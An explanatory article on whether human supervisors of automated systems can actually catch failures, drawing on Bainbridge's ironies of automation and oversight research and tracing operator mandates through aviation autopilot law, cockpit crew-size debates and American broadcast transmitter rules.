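# Nominal human supervision of automated systems in aviation, broadcasting and securities trading

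## What separates effective supervision from nominal supervision?

Laws and professional rules often require a person to operate, attend or monitor an automated system. Such a requirement is an operator mandate. Aviation rules hold a pilot responsible for an aircraft flying on autopilot. For decades American broadcasting rules put a licensed operator in charge of the transmitter, and securities rules expect trading firms to supervise the programs that send their orders. The usual reason for a mandate is safety, so that someone is there to notice and correct the problem if the machine fails. Since the mid-twentieth century, psychologists have studied whether that person can actually do so.

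In a partly automated car, the car steers and brakes while the driver sits behind the wheel, ready to take control. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) collects measurements showing that drivers typically need around 10 seconds to regain basic control, based on several studies, and 30 to 40 seconds to drive adequately again, based on one. At 100 km/h, the car travels about 280 metres in 10 seconds. If it fails to recognise a lorry 100 metres ahead, even a sober, licensed and alert driver may be unable to take over in time to prevent a crash.

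### Controlling a machine and watching one

Engineers use the term supervisory control for work in which a machine does the continuous task while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. The name comes from management. A manager gives staff instructions, hears how the work is going and changes the instructions, and the supervisor of a machine does much the same through a computer. The job includes planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing faults, stepping in and learning from what happened, and someone can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

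*In, On, and Out of the Loop* (Barshi, 2024) uses a coffee maker to explain how supervision differs from direct control. A person who sets the timer and goes to bed is out of the loop. A person driving a manual car through rush-hour traffic is in the loop, with direct control. A supervisor is "on the loop", which Barshi, a NASA researcher and pilot, considers the tricky position. Someone supervising the coffee maker all night would need it to show its current state, and would have to know the order of the states and the conditions under which a change from one to the next might fail. An alarm clock set to ring just before each change would help. Airliners have a roughly similar display, which shows pilots the automation's current mode, but the automation still surprises them.

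People who control a system directly get constant feedback, because the system responds to each action and an odd response may indicate a fault. Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, reports Wickens and Kessel's finding that people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored an automated one. However, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people performed better by hand on a single control loop but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. An autopilot can therefore improve the flying while making the pilot less able to detect its faults.

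### Nominal supervision and rubber-stamping

Supervision is effective when the person can notice a failure, understand it and correct it in time. It is nominal when a rule or job title assigns it to someone who has no real ability to prevent or correct a failure. "Nominal" is a descriptive term, not a legal one, and does not imply bad faith, since the supervisor may be working very hard. Whether supervision is effective also depends on the failure. The driver of an automated car is an effective supervisor when the fuel runs low, but a nominal one when the car fails to detect a lorry 100 metres ahead.

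Two established terms overlap with nominal supervision. Rubber-stamping means approving whatever the machine proposes. Wagner calls a system quasi-automated when it is automated in all but name and people only rubber-stamp its results. His cases include border guards, who have 12 seconds on average to judge a traveller, by one estimate from the European Union's border agency, and outsourced Facebook moderators, who have a few seconds per item. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions, so a company that adds a token human may escape the restriction. Nominal supervision is broader in one respect because it also covers a person watching a machine that runs without needing approval, such as a transmitter.

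Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation: too little time, poor qualifications, heavy personal liability, weak support, a job that makes the person adapt to the machine, missing information and no authority to change the outcome. Heavy liability suggests that the person is there to absorb blame, though it doesn't itself stop them from catching a fault. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this role after the part of a car that takes the impact in a crash. As a test of authority, Wagner expects a real decision-maker to overrule the machine regularly. But even an excellent supervisor would hardly ever overrule a very reliable machine, so a low override rate doesn't distinguish effective supervision from rubber-stamping.

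### Six conditions

Wagner's signs and Bainbridge's paper together cover most of what a supervisor needs: information, attention, understanding, skill, time, and both the authority and a working means to intervene. Lacking any one of these can be enough to make supervision nominal.

Information means that signs of the failure reach the supervisor. An automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings normal until the problem is beyond control. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Attention means that the person is looking when the sign appears. This is difficult when almost nothing happens, and people tend to check a reliable machine less than its risk warrants (automation complacency). Barshi thinks a lapse of this kind contributed to the loss of Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, in which the crew probably did not recognise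 that their Boeing 747 had stayed in "heading" steering mode and never changed to "navigation".

Understanding is knowing what the sign means, what the machine is doing and what will happen next. Skill is being able to carry out the remedy. An operator may know exactly which variable to lower and still send the plant swinging back and forth around the target. There is enough time only if the interval between the first visible sign and irreversible harm is longer than the person needs to notice, work out and fix the problem.

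Authority requires permission to intervene and a control that works. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to do something, such as a broken stop button, and includes cases where a workplace ignores the person's actions by default. Lack of authority may weaken the other conditions too. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to its crash, than participants who had one. These are reports of feelings, though, and a person who feels ignorant may still spot a fault.

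### Where other lists differ

Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions of their own. The person must be able to change what the system does or its effects (causal power), know enough about the situation (epistemic access), be able to choose an action and follow through (self-control, which includes staying attentive) and want to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). Most of the six fit within these four. The exceptions are skill and time, which Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave out. In their view, competence helps a person meet the other conditions and time pressure undermines them. If an override is available for only a split second, for example, the person loses causal power. This approach is philosophically tidy but less useful for judging rules, because a training requirement can improve skill without increasing the available time.

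The disagreement over intentions has more substance. None of the six conditions concerns what the supervisor wants, so a person could meet them all and still choose not to intervene. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must recruit the best candidates and also check the hiring software for unfairness, when the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper. Having to file a report after every override can also discourage intervention. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) accepts the four conditions and adds that satisfying work may encourage the right intentions, but concedes that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad ones. Motive is a fair addition to the list, although it can't make up for a lack of time to react, as in the case of the car driver.

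A quite different account comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, agree that presence is not enough, since a person may do nothing more than push a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts on which those reasons depend. An image classifier in their example fails this condition because it distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it had, but would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Under "tracing", at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it.

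Neither condition requires an operator who can step in. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking, which looks at whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons, with classic control engineering, which looks at the causal link between controller and machine. A transmitter that shuts itself off when it begins to interfere with other stations could qualify as under meaningful human control with nobody in the building, if the engineer who built it understands it and answers for it. By the six conditions, it would have no supervisor. The two judgements are compatible because meaningful human control concerns whether people govern the machine, while the six conditions concern whether a particular watcher can rescue it, which is what an operator mandate is supposed to guarantee.

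The two philosophical accounts also disagree about wrongdoing. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon to gain an advantage has meaningful control of it. The same commander would fail Sterz and colleagues' test for lacking fitting intentions. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* describes the concept as still relatively vague and contested in law.

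### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why supervisors lose these abilities as automation improves. Her five-page paper deals mainly with process plants. It draws on other people's studies and on reasoning about what the job demands, and reports no new experiment.

The argument begins with a designer who considers the operator unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, mainly watching for faults and taking over when one appears. The designer also makes mistakes, and the operator has to deal with them.

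Automation then removes the practice that those remaining tasks require. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few smooth actions, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner again. The operator also has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual.

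Knowledge also fades without practice, because people learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators who have to take over in an emergency also have no time to learn the current state of the process, whereas operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it.

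Citing laboratory work on vigilance, Bainbridge says that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Operators therefore need alarms, but someone must then notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. If a plant has a computer because it can weigh more factors, and faster, than a person can, the operator can't check its decisions as they are made. Bainbridge calls monitoring such a computer an impossible task, because the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, using the same judgement that the designer had thought inadequate.

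Lisanne Bainbridge's remedies in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) include a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice and "alarms on alarms". She acknowledged that simulators cannot reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, and noted that the most successful systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she did not rely on the operator. She argued that the automatic response must be reliable whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

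Later assessments have mostly agreed with her. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three technology-dependent fields to find where the ironies persist. Strauch, a retired investigator from the American National Transportation Safety Board, judged the problems still unresolved in 2017. His count of 1,800 scholarly works citing her paper by November 2016 measures its influence, but the accidents he matches to her ironies are better evidence that the problems persist. Accidents alone, however, can't show how often supervisors succeed. Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019) argue in *History and future of human-automation interaction* that the problem has become more urgent because untrained members of the public now supervise machines, especially cars, in settings where they may have only seconds to react.

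Sterz and colleagues call the research on human oversight mixed and point to studies in which people did catch a machine's errors. Bainbridge herself remarked that people working without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. "Impossible" seems right for checking a fast computer's decisions one by one, but too strong for catching slow failures that leave a person time to think.

### The chance of a rescue

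Once a machine has failed, a supervisor has to get through three steps in order, and the chance of a rescue is the product of the chances at each step:

P(rescue) = P(notice) × P(diagnose, given notice) × P(correct in time, given diagnosis)

Suppose, for illustration, that a supervisor succeeds at each of the three steps 80% of the time. The chance of rescue is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so a supervisor who is fairly good at every step would still fail to rescue the system nearly half the time. Success at the first step depends mostly on information and attention, at the second mostly on understanding, and at the third on skill, time and authority.

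A supervisor who notices a fault late has less time to correct it, which lowers the last probability in the formula. Tests used to estimate the probabilities can overstate how often supervisors notice faults, because a person who knows that a fault is coming will notice it far more often than one who has watched a machine work properly for months. The formula also leaves out the harm a supervisor does by overriding a machine that was right.

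If the failure is fast, so that the chance of correcting it in time drops to 0.05 while the other two probabilities stay at 0.8, the chance of rescue falls to about 3%. Training that raises the chance of diagnosis from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the chance of rescue to 3.6%. If the machine is instead changed to give the supervisor more warning, raising the chance of timely correction to 0.5, the chance of rescue increases to 32%.

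## How did pilots become answerable for what the autopilot does?

The first autopilots took over only a small part of the pilot's job. Early aeroplanes were hard to hold steady, so the American inventor Lawrence Sperry built a device to do it. It measured the aircraft's tilt with a gyroscope, a spinning wheel that keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft tilts around it. *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* (Elish and Hwang, 2015) describes how Sperry linked the gyroscope to an electric motor, which pulled the cables that moved the aircraft's control surfaces. The device worked on two of the three axes about which an aircraft turns. It first flew successfully in New York in 1913, and Sperry demonstrated it in France the following June. On 31 December 1913, Orville Wright used a rival stabiliser, which relied on pendulums, to fly seven circuits of a field near Dayton, Ohio, with his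 hands above his head.

These devices freed the pilot's hands, but the pilot still had to take off, navigate, manage the engine, watch for other aircraft and land. Even so, a newspaper announced in a 1916 headline that a similar invention made airships "foolproof".

By the early 1930s an autopilot could hold a passenger aircraft on a set course, but not smoothly. According to Time's *Practiced Robot*, Eastern Air Transport tried a Sperry "robot" pilot in one of its airliners and found that it slammed the controls back and forth, straining them and jerking the aircraft about. A pilot could easily have noticed that kind of fault. Autopilots improved gradually, and airlines did not use them widely until after the Second World War.

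The next generation of autopilots could also navigate and land. In 1947 an American military transport flew from Newfoundland to England, controlled by a programme on punched cards. It picked up radio signals from a Coast Guard cutter, followed a beam from Droitwich and landed automatically on another beam at Brize Norton. According to the Time report that Elish and Hwang quote, the crew checked the course and watched the instruments, but most of them had little to do, so they played cards and read books. A year earlier, a Chicago reporter had predicted that the pilot of a fully automatic airliner would only have to monitor the equipment from take-off until the aircraft stopped.

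### *Brouse v. United States*

On the morning of 18 July 1947, an army Black Widow fighter was flying on autopilot over Wauseon, Ohio, at 220 mph when it hit a small Aeronca Cub. The collision killed the Cub's owner and pilot, Walter Hyde Jr., 23, and his passenger, Joanne Kyle, an 18-year-old high-school student. Two lawsuits followed under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people claim compensation from the US government for its employees' negligence. The federal District Court for northern Ohio decided them together in *Brouse v. United States* (1949).

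The two sides barely disputed the facts. The army pilot testified that he had kept a constant lookout, checking all directions every 15 seconds, and had not seen the Cub before the collision. He did not know he had hit another aircraft until he got back to base. Nobody produced evidence that Hyde had been careless.

Judge Freed held the government liable for failing to keep a proper lookout and for failing to follow the Civil Aeronautics Board's rules and other rules on safe operation. He called it "unavoidable" that those in charge of an aircraft "under robot control" must keep a proper and constant lookout. The duty was particularly clear here because the fighter was crossing a recognised airway. He concluded that a proper lookout would have prevented the collision. He awarded $6,500 for the financial loss that Hyde's death caused his father, $2,800 for the destroyed Cub and $10,582.50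 for Kyle's death.

The opinion does not work out how far the fighter flew between looks, but the sum is short:

220 miles per hour × 15 seconds ÷ 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 0.9 miles

If the pilot's account was accurate, he flew about 0.9 miles (1.5 km) between looks in any given direction. He could have missed a stationary object slightly less than that distance ahead, and it would have been under the fighter's nose before he looked that way again. The Cub was moving too, so the gap could have closed faster or more slowly, depending on the Cub's direction.

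This doesn't make the pilot's task impossible. If he could have seen the Cub from three miles away, he would have had about three chances to spot it, so he may have looked carelessly or less often than he claimed. Judge Freed didn't say which. The judge seems to have inferred largely from the collision itself that the pilot kept a poor lookout, and did not consider how visible a small aircraft is from a fighter or how long anyone can keep a constant lookout.

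There was no sign that the autopilot had failed. It held the aircraft in steady flight, as its designers intended, and had no means of detecting other traffic. *Brouse* established that a pilot using an autopilot was still responsible for watching for other aircraft. The pilot was answerable in the sense that his conduct decided the case, but the government paid the damages.

### Later cases and the present rules

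Elish and Hwang date the first lawsuits over autopilots to the 1950s. Early defendants were typically airlines. In *Nelson v. American Airlines* (1968), an autopilot malfunctioned a day after one of its components was replaced, causing a sudden manoeuvre that injured a passenger. A jury cleared the airline, but a California appeal court reversed the verdict because the airline had to prove that the cause was unknown and unpreventable.

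Pilots could also be negligent for leaving the autopilot off. In *Klein v. United States* (1975), the court blamed the pilot of a small aircraft that crashed in a jet's wake, partly because the autopilot would have corrected for the turbulence. In a 1981 case, another court blamed a pilot who flew into cloud without using his autopilot.

Manufacturers have usually fared better. After an airliner flew into a mountain, the plaintiff in *Goldsmith v. Martin Marietta* (1962) argued that the crew had unknowingly switched off the autopilot because its switch had no guard. The autopilot's maker, Bendix, won because its manual warned about accidental operation. A manufacturer can lose if there is good evidence of a defect, although crashes destroy most of the evidence. Piper Aircraft, for example, lost a case over an autopilot that malfunctioned when the pilot needed to disengage it.

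In the United States, the pilot's responsibility comes from section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, under which the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. Using an autopilot doesn't change this. The authority is real, since the pilot can switch off the autopilot and, in an emergency, break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires. Courts have consistently upheld the principle, although a proven defect can still shift liability to a manufacturer.

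Section 91.113 requires everyone operating an aircraft to stay vigilant enough to see and avoid other aircraft whenever the weather permits, even when flying by instruments. Airline crews may not use the autopilot below certain heights, which depend partly on how far the aircraft could drop if the autopilot malfunctioned. Each pilot of an airliner must also have a control that quickly disengages the autopilot.

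The 2011 Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for certifying autopilots in small aeroplanes allowed a three-second delay between the pilot recognising a malfunction and starting to correct it during climb, cruise or descent, and a one-second delay during manoeuvres and approach. Elish and Hwang knew of no studies that supported these figures, and neither did two aviation lawyers who had looked into the question in 1983. The FAA replaced the underlying rule with more general requirements in 2017.

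Both delays began only after the pilot had recognised the malfunction. A test on this basis shows whether a pilot who has noticed a fault can still save the aircraft, but not how long noticing takes. After hours of uneventful cruising, that could be much more than three seconds. The lookout rule has a similar gap, because it requires vigilance without limiting how long one person must sustain it.

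### How many people should be in the cockpit?

One pilot has final responsibility, but regulators decide how many people share the work. In 1931, American rules required a copilot only on transports that could carry at least 15 passengers or weighed at least 15,000 pounds. Most airliners were smaller and had a single pilot, according to the chronology in McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf's *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (1981). Two-person crews came into general use with the Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2 in 1933. Pan American also began to carry a mechanic to make repairs in flight or at remote stops, and by 1935 its flying boats had a flight engineer with his own station.

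After a series of accidents involving four-engined aircraft, the Civil Aeronautics Board held hearings in 1947 on whether to require a third crew member. Pilots and flight engineers argued that heavier traffic, complex aircraft, constant radio communication and harder navigation were tiring crews. Airlines replied that domestic flights no longer needed the engineer's old duties, such as repairs at remote airfields. Only Eastern and TWA supported a third crew member, and both had already committed to the Lockheed Constellation, which had a seat for one. The Board sided with the unions in 1948 and required a flight engineer on every transport with a certified take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

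Weight is a crude guide to cockpit workload, and in 1965 the FAA stopped using a weight limit to set the minimum crew for newer aircraft and based it on workload instead. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots the same year. Pilots and flight engineers also fought over who should occupy the third seat. In 1961 federal mediators decided one such dispute in favour of the pilots, and labour action then spread to other airlines.

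The crew size on a Boeing 737 depended on the airline as well as the aircraft. The FAA certified the 737 for a crew of two in 1967, but in 1970 arbitrators set United's crew at three for the length of the next union contract. A year later an arbitrator approved two for Aloha Airlines, because it flew in light traffic and fair weather, but endorsed three for other American operators. Pilots at the airline Wien went on strike in 1977 when the company cut the crew to two, and a presidential board settled the strike in the company's favour in 1979.

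### The 1981 task force

The argument reached a crisis over the McDonnell Douglas DC-9-80, which the FAA certified for two pilots in August 1980. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main American pilots' union, wanted three. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* reported that President Reagan appointed a task force in March 1981 after an agreement with the union averted a walkout. Its members, who had 120 days to complete their work, were John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, Fred Drinkwater of NASA and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf of the Air Force.

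The union and its allies said that two pilots often had too much to do, that automation was less reliable than manufacturers claimed and sometimes added work, and that a third pair of eyes would help avoid collisions. A third person could also help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines cited the safety record of two-person jets. They argued that automation had removed the need for a third person, who might get bored and distract the other two.

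McLucas and colleagues compiled 230 accidents involving American scheduled passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor in 74 of them, and the table lists these as crew-related.

| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
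| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and most of it came from the Boeing 747, whose accidents were largely turbulence injuries. The comparison of crew-related rates reverses between departures and flight hours because the three-person jets flew for about 1.8 hours per departure and the two-person jets for about 0.9. McLucas and colleagues preferred to count departures because most accidents happen near airports. That makes sense for accidents overall, but flight hours are arguably a better measure of how well crews monitor a long cruise.

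Other evidence was just as mixed. In voluntary reports to NASA, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported near-collisions that they had noticed in time to take evasive action, the third crew member had seen the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. That is about what one would expect if all three were equally good at looking, and it doesn't show that the other two would have missed the aircraft. Actual collisions were too rare to settle anything, and one involved a DC-9 that had a fully qualified captain in the spare cockpit seat as well as its two pilots.

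McLucas and colleagues concluded that the two safety records were statistically indistinguishable and that two-person aircraft were therefore at least as safe. They found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots, saw no safety reason to add a third, and thought the same could be true of the coming Boeing 757 and 767 and Airbus A310. The record includes more than 19 million two-person departures, which makes it good evidence against a large difference in safety. It is weaker evidence that a third person adds nothing, because the two groups flew different aircraft on different routes and none of the accident investigations had considered crew size.

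Manufacturers also measured workload in a way that left out mental work. The DC-9-80 had two digital computers, either of which could run its whole flight guidance system, and pilots moved from one phase of flight to the next by selecting modes. Douglas counted fewer visible tasks on this aircraft than on the older DC-9-50 and concluded that the workload was lower. It conceded that the count excluded mental work, and two airline pilots who flew the DC-9-80 testified that the system still needed monitoring. McLucas and colleagues accepted the method because no generally accepted measure of mental workload existed, but recommended research into better measures. The crew-size decision therefore rested partly on a count of visible tasks at a time when pilots' work was shifting to monitoring.

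### One pilot at the controls

Large airliners now need at least two pilots. In the United Kingdom, legislation requires this for public transport aircraft above 5,700 kg, according to *Single-Pilot Airline Operations*. In 2017, Airbus and Dassault asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider whether one pilot might be enough, according to the Bosnian-language Forbes article *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Supporters say that little happens during a long cruise, that airlines would save money and need fewer pilots, who are scarce, and that crews have been shrinking since the 1950s, when a cockpit might also hold a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator.

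Under one proposal, single-pilot operations, one pilot could fly the whole trip. Under another, extended minimum-crew operations, two pilots would be on board but one would rest during parts of the cruise. European guidance already allows one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, with another 20 minutes to recover before taking control. The second proposal would keep one pilot away from the cockpit for around two and a half hours.

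EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace research centres to assess the risks of having fewer pilots at the controls. They reviewed earlier studies, interviewed people in the industry, and ran a large survey and two experiments in Airbus simulators. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that nobody could currently show that extended minimum-crew operations were as safe as flying with two pilots at the controls.

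A second pilot who has been asleep may not be able to help immediately. Earlier research suggests that grogginess can impair people for up to 35 minutes after they wake. The project's simulator experiment found no such effect on crew performance, but it had few participants. In the simulator trials, the woken pilot was supposed to stay out of all actions and decisions for 15 minutes, and most participants struggled to follow this rule. The rule seemed especially unrealistic when the woken pilot was the captain. A flight could therefore satisfy a requirement that only counts the pilots on board, even though the second pilot may be unable to help properly in an emergency for 15 minutes or more after waking.

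A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. One participant chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and nobody caught the mistake until the resting pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The aircraft would have to detect when the lone pilot became ill. In an earlier simulation study, a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to notice the illness. Rutten and colleagues found that current sensors could not match a human colleague, especially when the illness was partial or subtle. Toilet breaks are awkward too, since healthy pilots take them just over two hours apart on average.

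This conclusion rests more on missing evidence than on proven danger. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to use to support crew handovers, so the researchers could not estimate how well these would work. Better equipment could change the conclusion. The financial case also looked weaker than supporters suggest, because Rutten and colleagues expected no economic benefit unless regulators also relaxed the limits on crews' working hours.

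Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported in January that EASA had moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. In June the agency said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead (AINonline, *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants in the cockpit first, including systems that manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and watch for security threats. By September, EASA said it had no timeline for changing the rules and did not foresee single-pilot operations within a decade (AFM.aero, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns*, 2025).

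Airbus accepted the findings and said that safe flight would, for the foreseeable future, need a "well-rested and competent human pilot in command" of a robust system with suitable automation, which does not rule out the other pilot being asleep.

Pilot unions oppose both proposals. ALPA argues that two pilots sitting side by side coordinate through nods and gestures as well as speech, and that one can spot the other's errors or failing judgement and quickly take over. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, told the assembly of the United Nations' aviation agency that automation can add safety for two pilots but cannot make up for the loss of one. The European Cockpit Association called the 2025 findings a "reality check", but warned that the motives behind the proposals remained. Unions have an interest in protecting pilots' jobs, as they did in 1981, but this time the regulator's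 researchers share their main safety concerns.

On 28 September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) announced that it would stop granting exemptions that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets certified for two, and would rescind existing ones. National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026) attributes the decision partly to widespread breaches of the exemptions' conditions, including falsified records. The FAA also estimated that these jets, when flown by one pilot, had accidents at about twice the rate of other single-pilot Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. Both groups had one pilot, so the comparison can't show how many of the accidents a second pilot would have prevented.

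## Why did American broadcasters need a licensed operator, and what happened when the rule ended?

Supervising a broadcast transmitter is less risky than supervising an airliner because the supervisor can make a transmitter safe by switching it off. Listeners lose their programme, but the fault does no further harm. American law nevertheless required a licensed person to operate almost every broadcast transmitter for most of the twentieth century, and ordinary stations could not legally leave one unwatched until December 1995.

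*Regulatory History*, a chapter from a handbook on unattended broadcasting, traces the operator's job through decades of orders by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American broadcasting regulator. Before 1950 the operator had to be at the transmitter site. The operator switched the transmitter on and off, read its meters, logged the readings every half hour and adjusted anything that had drifted. The readings included the voltage and current in the final amplifier, the current in the antenna and the transmitting frequency, and they showed whether the station was keeping to its licensed power and frequency.

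A station that uses too much power can drown out a distant station on the same frequency. A station that drifts off its frequency, or lets the programme vary the radio wave too strongly (overmodulation), can interfere with neighbouring channels. Stray signals can also disrupt other services, such as emergency crews' radios.

Many AM stations can also send their signal in the wrong direction. They use directional antennas, which are groups of towers carrying currents that differ in strength and timing. The combined signal is weak towards stations it might disturb. A 1996 FCC notice on measurements at stations with these antennas listed 1,877 respondents. AM signals travel much further at night, so many stations change their power or pattern around sunset. If a switch sticks and leaves a station on its daytime pattern, its signal may spoil reception of another station hundreds of miles away,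 even though the programme sounds normal in the studio. The operator could detect the fault only from the antenna readings.

### What section 318 required

Congress began licensing radio operators in 1910, largely because radio mattered to safety at sea. In 1926 Representative Griffin of New York argued that broadcasting did not need the same rule. He pointed out that locomotive engineers, who were responsible for passengers' lives, needed no federal licence, and he thought a station's owner could judge whether an operator was competent. Congress kept the requirement anyway, in the Radio Act of 1927 and then in section 318 of the Communications Act of 1934.

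Under section 318, only "a person holding an operator's license" could operate a station's transmitter. According to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, in 1937 Congress let the FCC waive this rule, but not for broadcasters. In 1960 Congress made an exception for stations that only relayed television signals, and in 1976 it extended the exception to other relay stations.

The section required a licensed operator but left the FCC to decide how much that person had to know, how far away they could be and what else they could do at the same time. Over the next sixty years, the FCC relaxed its requirements on all three.

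### Moving the operator away from the transmitter

In 1950 the FCC let educational FM stations operate transmitters of 10 watts or less by remote control. In 1953 it allowed the same for AM and FM stations of up to 10 kilowatts (kW), except AM stations with directional antennas. Stations had to ensure that a broken control line could not switch the transmitter on, and that any fault leaving the operator without control would shut it down.

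The broadcasters' trade association then asked the FCC to extend remote control to powerful stations and directional antennas. Three unions objected. The FCC's *Amendment of Sections 3.66, 3.274, and 3.572 of the Commission's Rules* (1957) sets out the evidence on both sides, mostly about how long faults kept stations off the air. The table adds percentages and hours calculated from the order's figures.

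| Stations | Hours of operation | Hours off the air | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 198 remotely controlled broadcast stations | 630,790.5 | about 252 | 0.04% |
| Average broadcast station, 1953 | not given | not given | 0.14% |
| 32 broadcast stations, 19 of them 50 kW, 1955 | 254,931.2 | 25.4 | 0.01% |
| Unattended radio beacons for aircraft, 1954–55 | 2,712,096 | 9,420 | 0.35% |

The association relied on the first two rows. At the 1953 rate, the 198 stations would have been off the air for about 883 hours in total, or 4.5 hours each, but they reported about 1.3 hours each.

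Some of that difference probably had nothing to do with remote control. The 198 stations were all fairly small and simple, since the rules allowed no others, and each had chosen to apply. The figure for the average station was also older, so newer transmitters may account for part of the improvement. The broadcast technicians' union, NABET, complained that the survey lacked minimal controls and that the association had not explained how it had done the survey.

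NABET also noted that only 89 of the 198 stations reported any outages, and that those 89 averaged 0.09%. This is consistent with the 0.04% for all 198 stations, since it divides roughly the same lost time among fewer stations. The other 109 may have had outages they didn't report. But if all 198 stations broadcast for similar lengths of time, those 109 would each have had to omit nearly six hours of silence from their reports to bring the overall rate up to 0.14%. Their outage rate would then have been twice that of the stations that did report outages, so missing reports alone probably don't explain the gap between 0.04% and 0.14%.

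The 32 stations in the third row did better than the remotely controlled ones. At least the 19 with 50 kW transmitters must have had operators on site, because the rules did not yet allow remote control at that power. NABET argued that a skilled operator on site could anticipate and prevent failures. But large stations probably also had better equipment and more money for maintenance, so this comparison is no fairer than the association's. The association described the aircraft beacons as 99.65% reliable, while the electrical workers' union, IBEW, described the same performance as 9,420 lost hours.

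Time off the air is also a poor measure of interference. A station that broadcasts all night at twice its permitted power has no outage, while one that shuts down to stop interfering with its neighbours does. The figures are decent evidence that small stations under remote control still served their listeners reliably, but they provide almost no evidence about whether those stations interfered with other stations' broadcasts.

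### The trials at larger stations

The association had some evidence from the kinds of station it wanted the FCC to include, but the trials were small. A trial at WIRO, a station with a directional antenna, lasted about 79 days but produced readings for only eight of them. IBEW said the remote readings on those days differed from the transmitter readings by more than the permitted 2%. At WOWO, the readings were outside the limit for 114 of 571 hours, or 20% of the time. NABET questioned whether the readings from some other trials were authentic, because the two sets agreed so exactly.

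Several of the trials also had an operator at the transmitter. At WSB, according to IBEW, the operator switched the transmitter on and off and reset overloaded relays, which the remote controls were supposed to do. The association replied that small differences between meters were insignificant and sent in more data. It conceded that WSB's transmitter was not yet reliable enough for remote control.

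The unions also worried that studio technicians were already fully occupied with programmes and could not realistically keep transmitter logs as well. They argued that regular readings let an operator spot trouble early, and that the reasoning behind remote control would eventually lead stations to drop the readings altogether. The unions had jobs to protect and broadcasters had wages to save, but the argument about technicians' attention holds regardless of those interests.

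The FCC sided with the broadcasters and refused to hold a hearing. It reasoned that remote-control equipment only repeats information over a line, so the equipment can't make a transmitter or an antenna less stable. That is a good response to the fear that the equipment would cause faults, but it doesn't show that a busy technician in a studio would notice them. The FCC also declined to require a spare transmitter, because it expected stations to look after their equipment to avoid losing revenue while off the air. Stations have much less incentive to prevent interference, since they can keep selling advertisements while disturbing someone else's signal.

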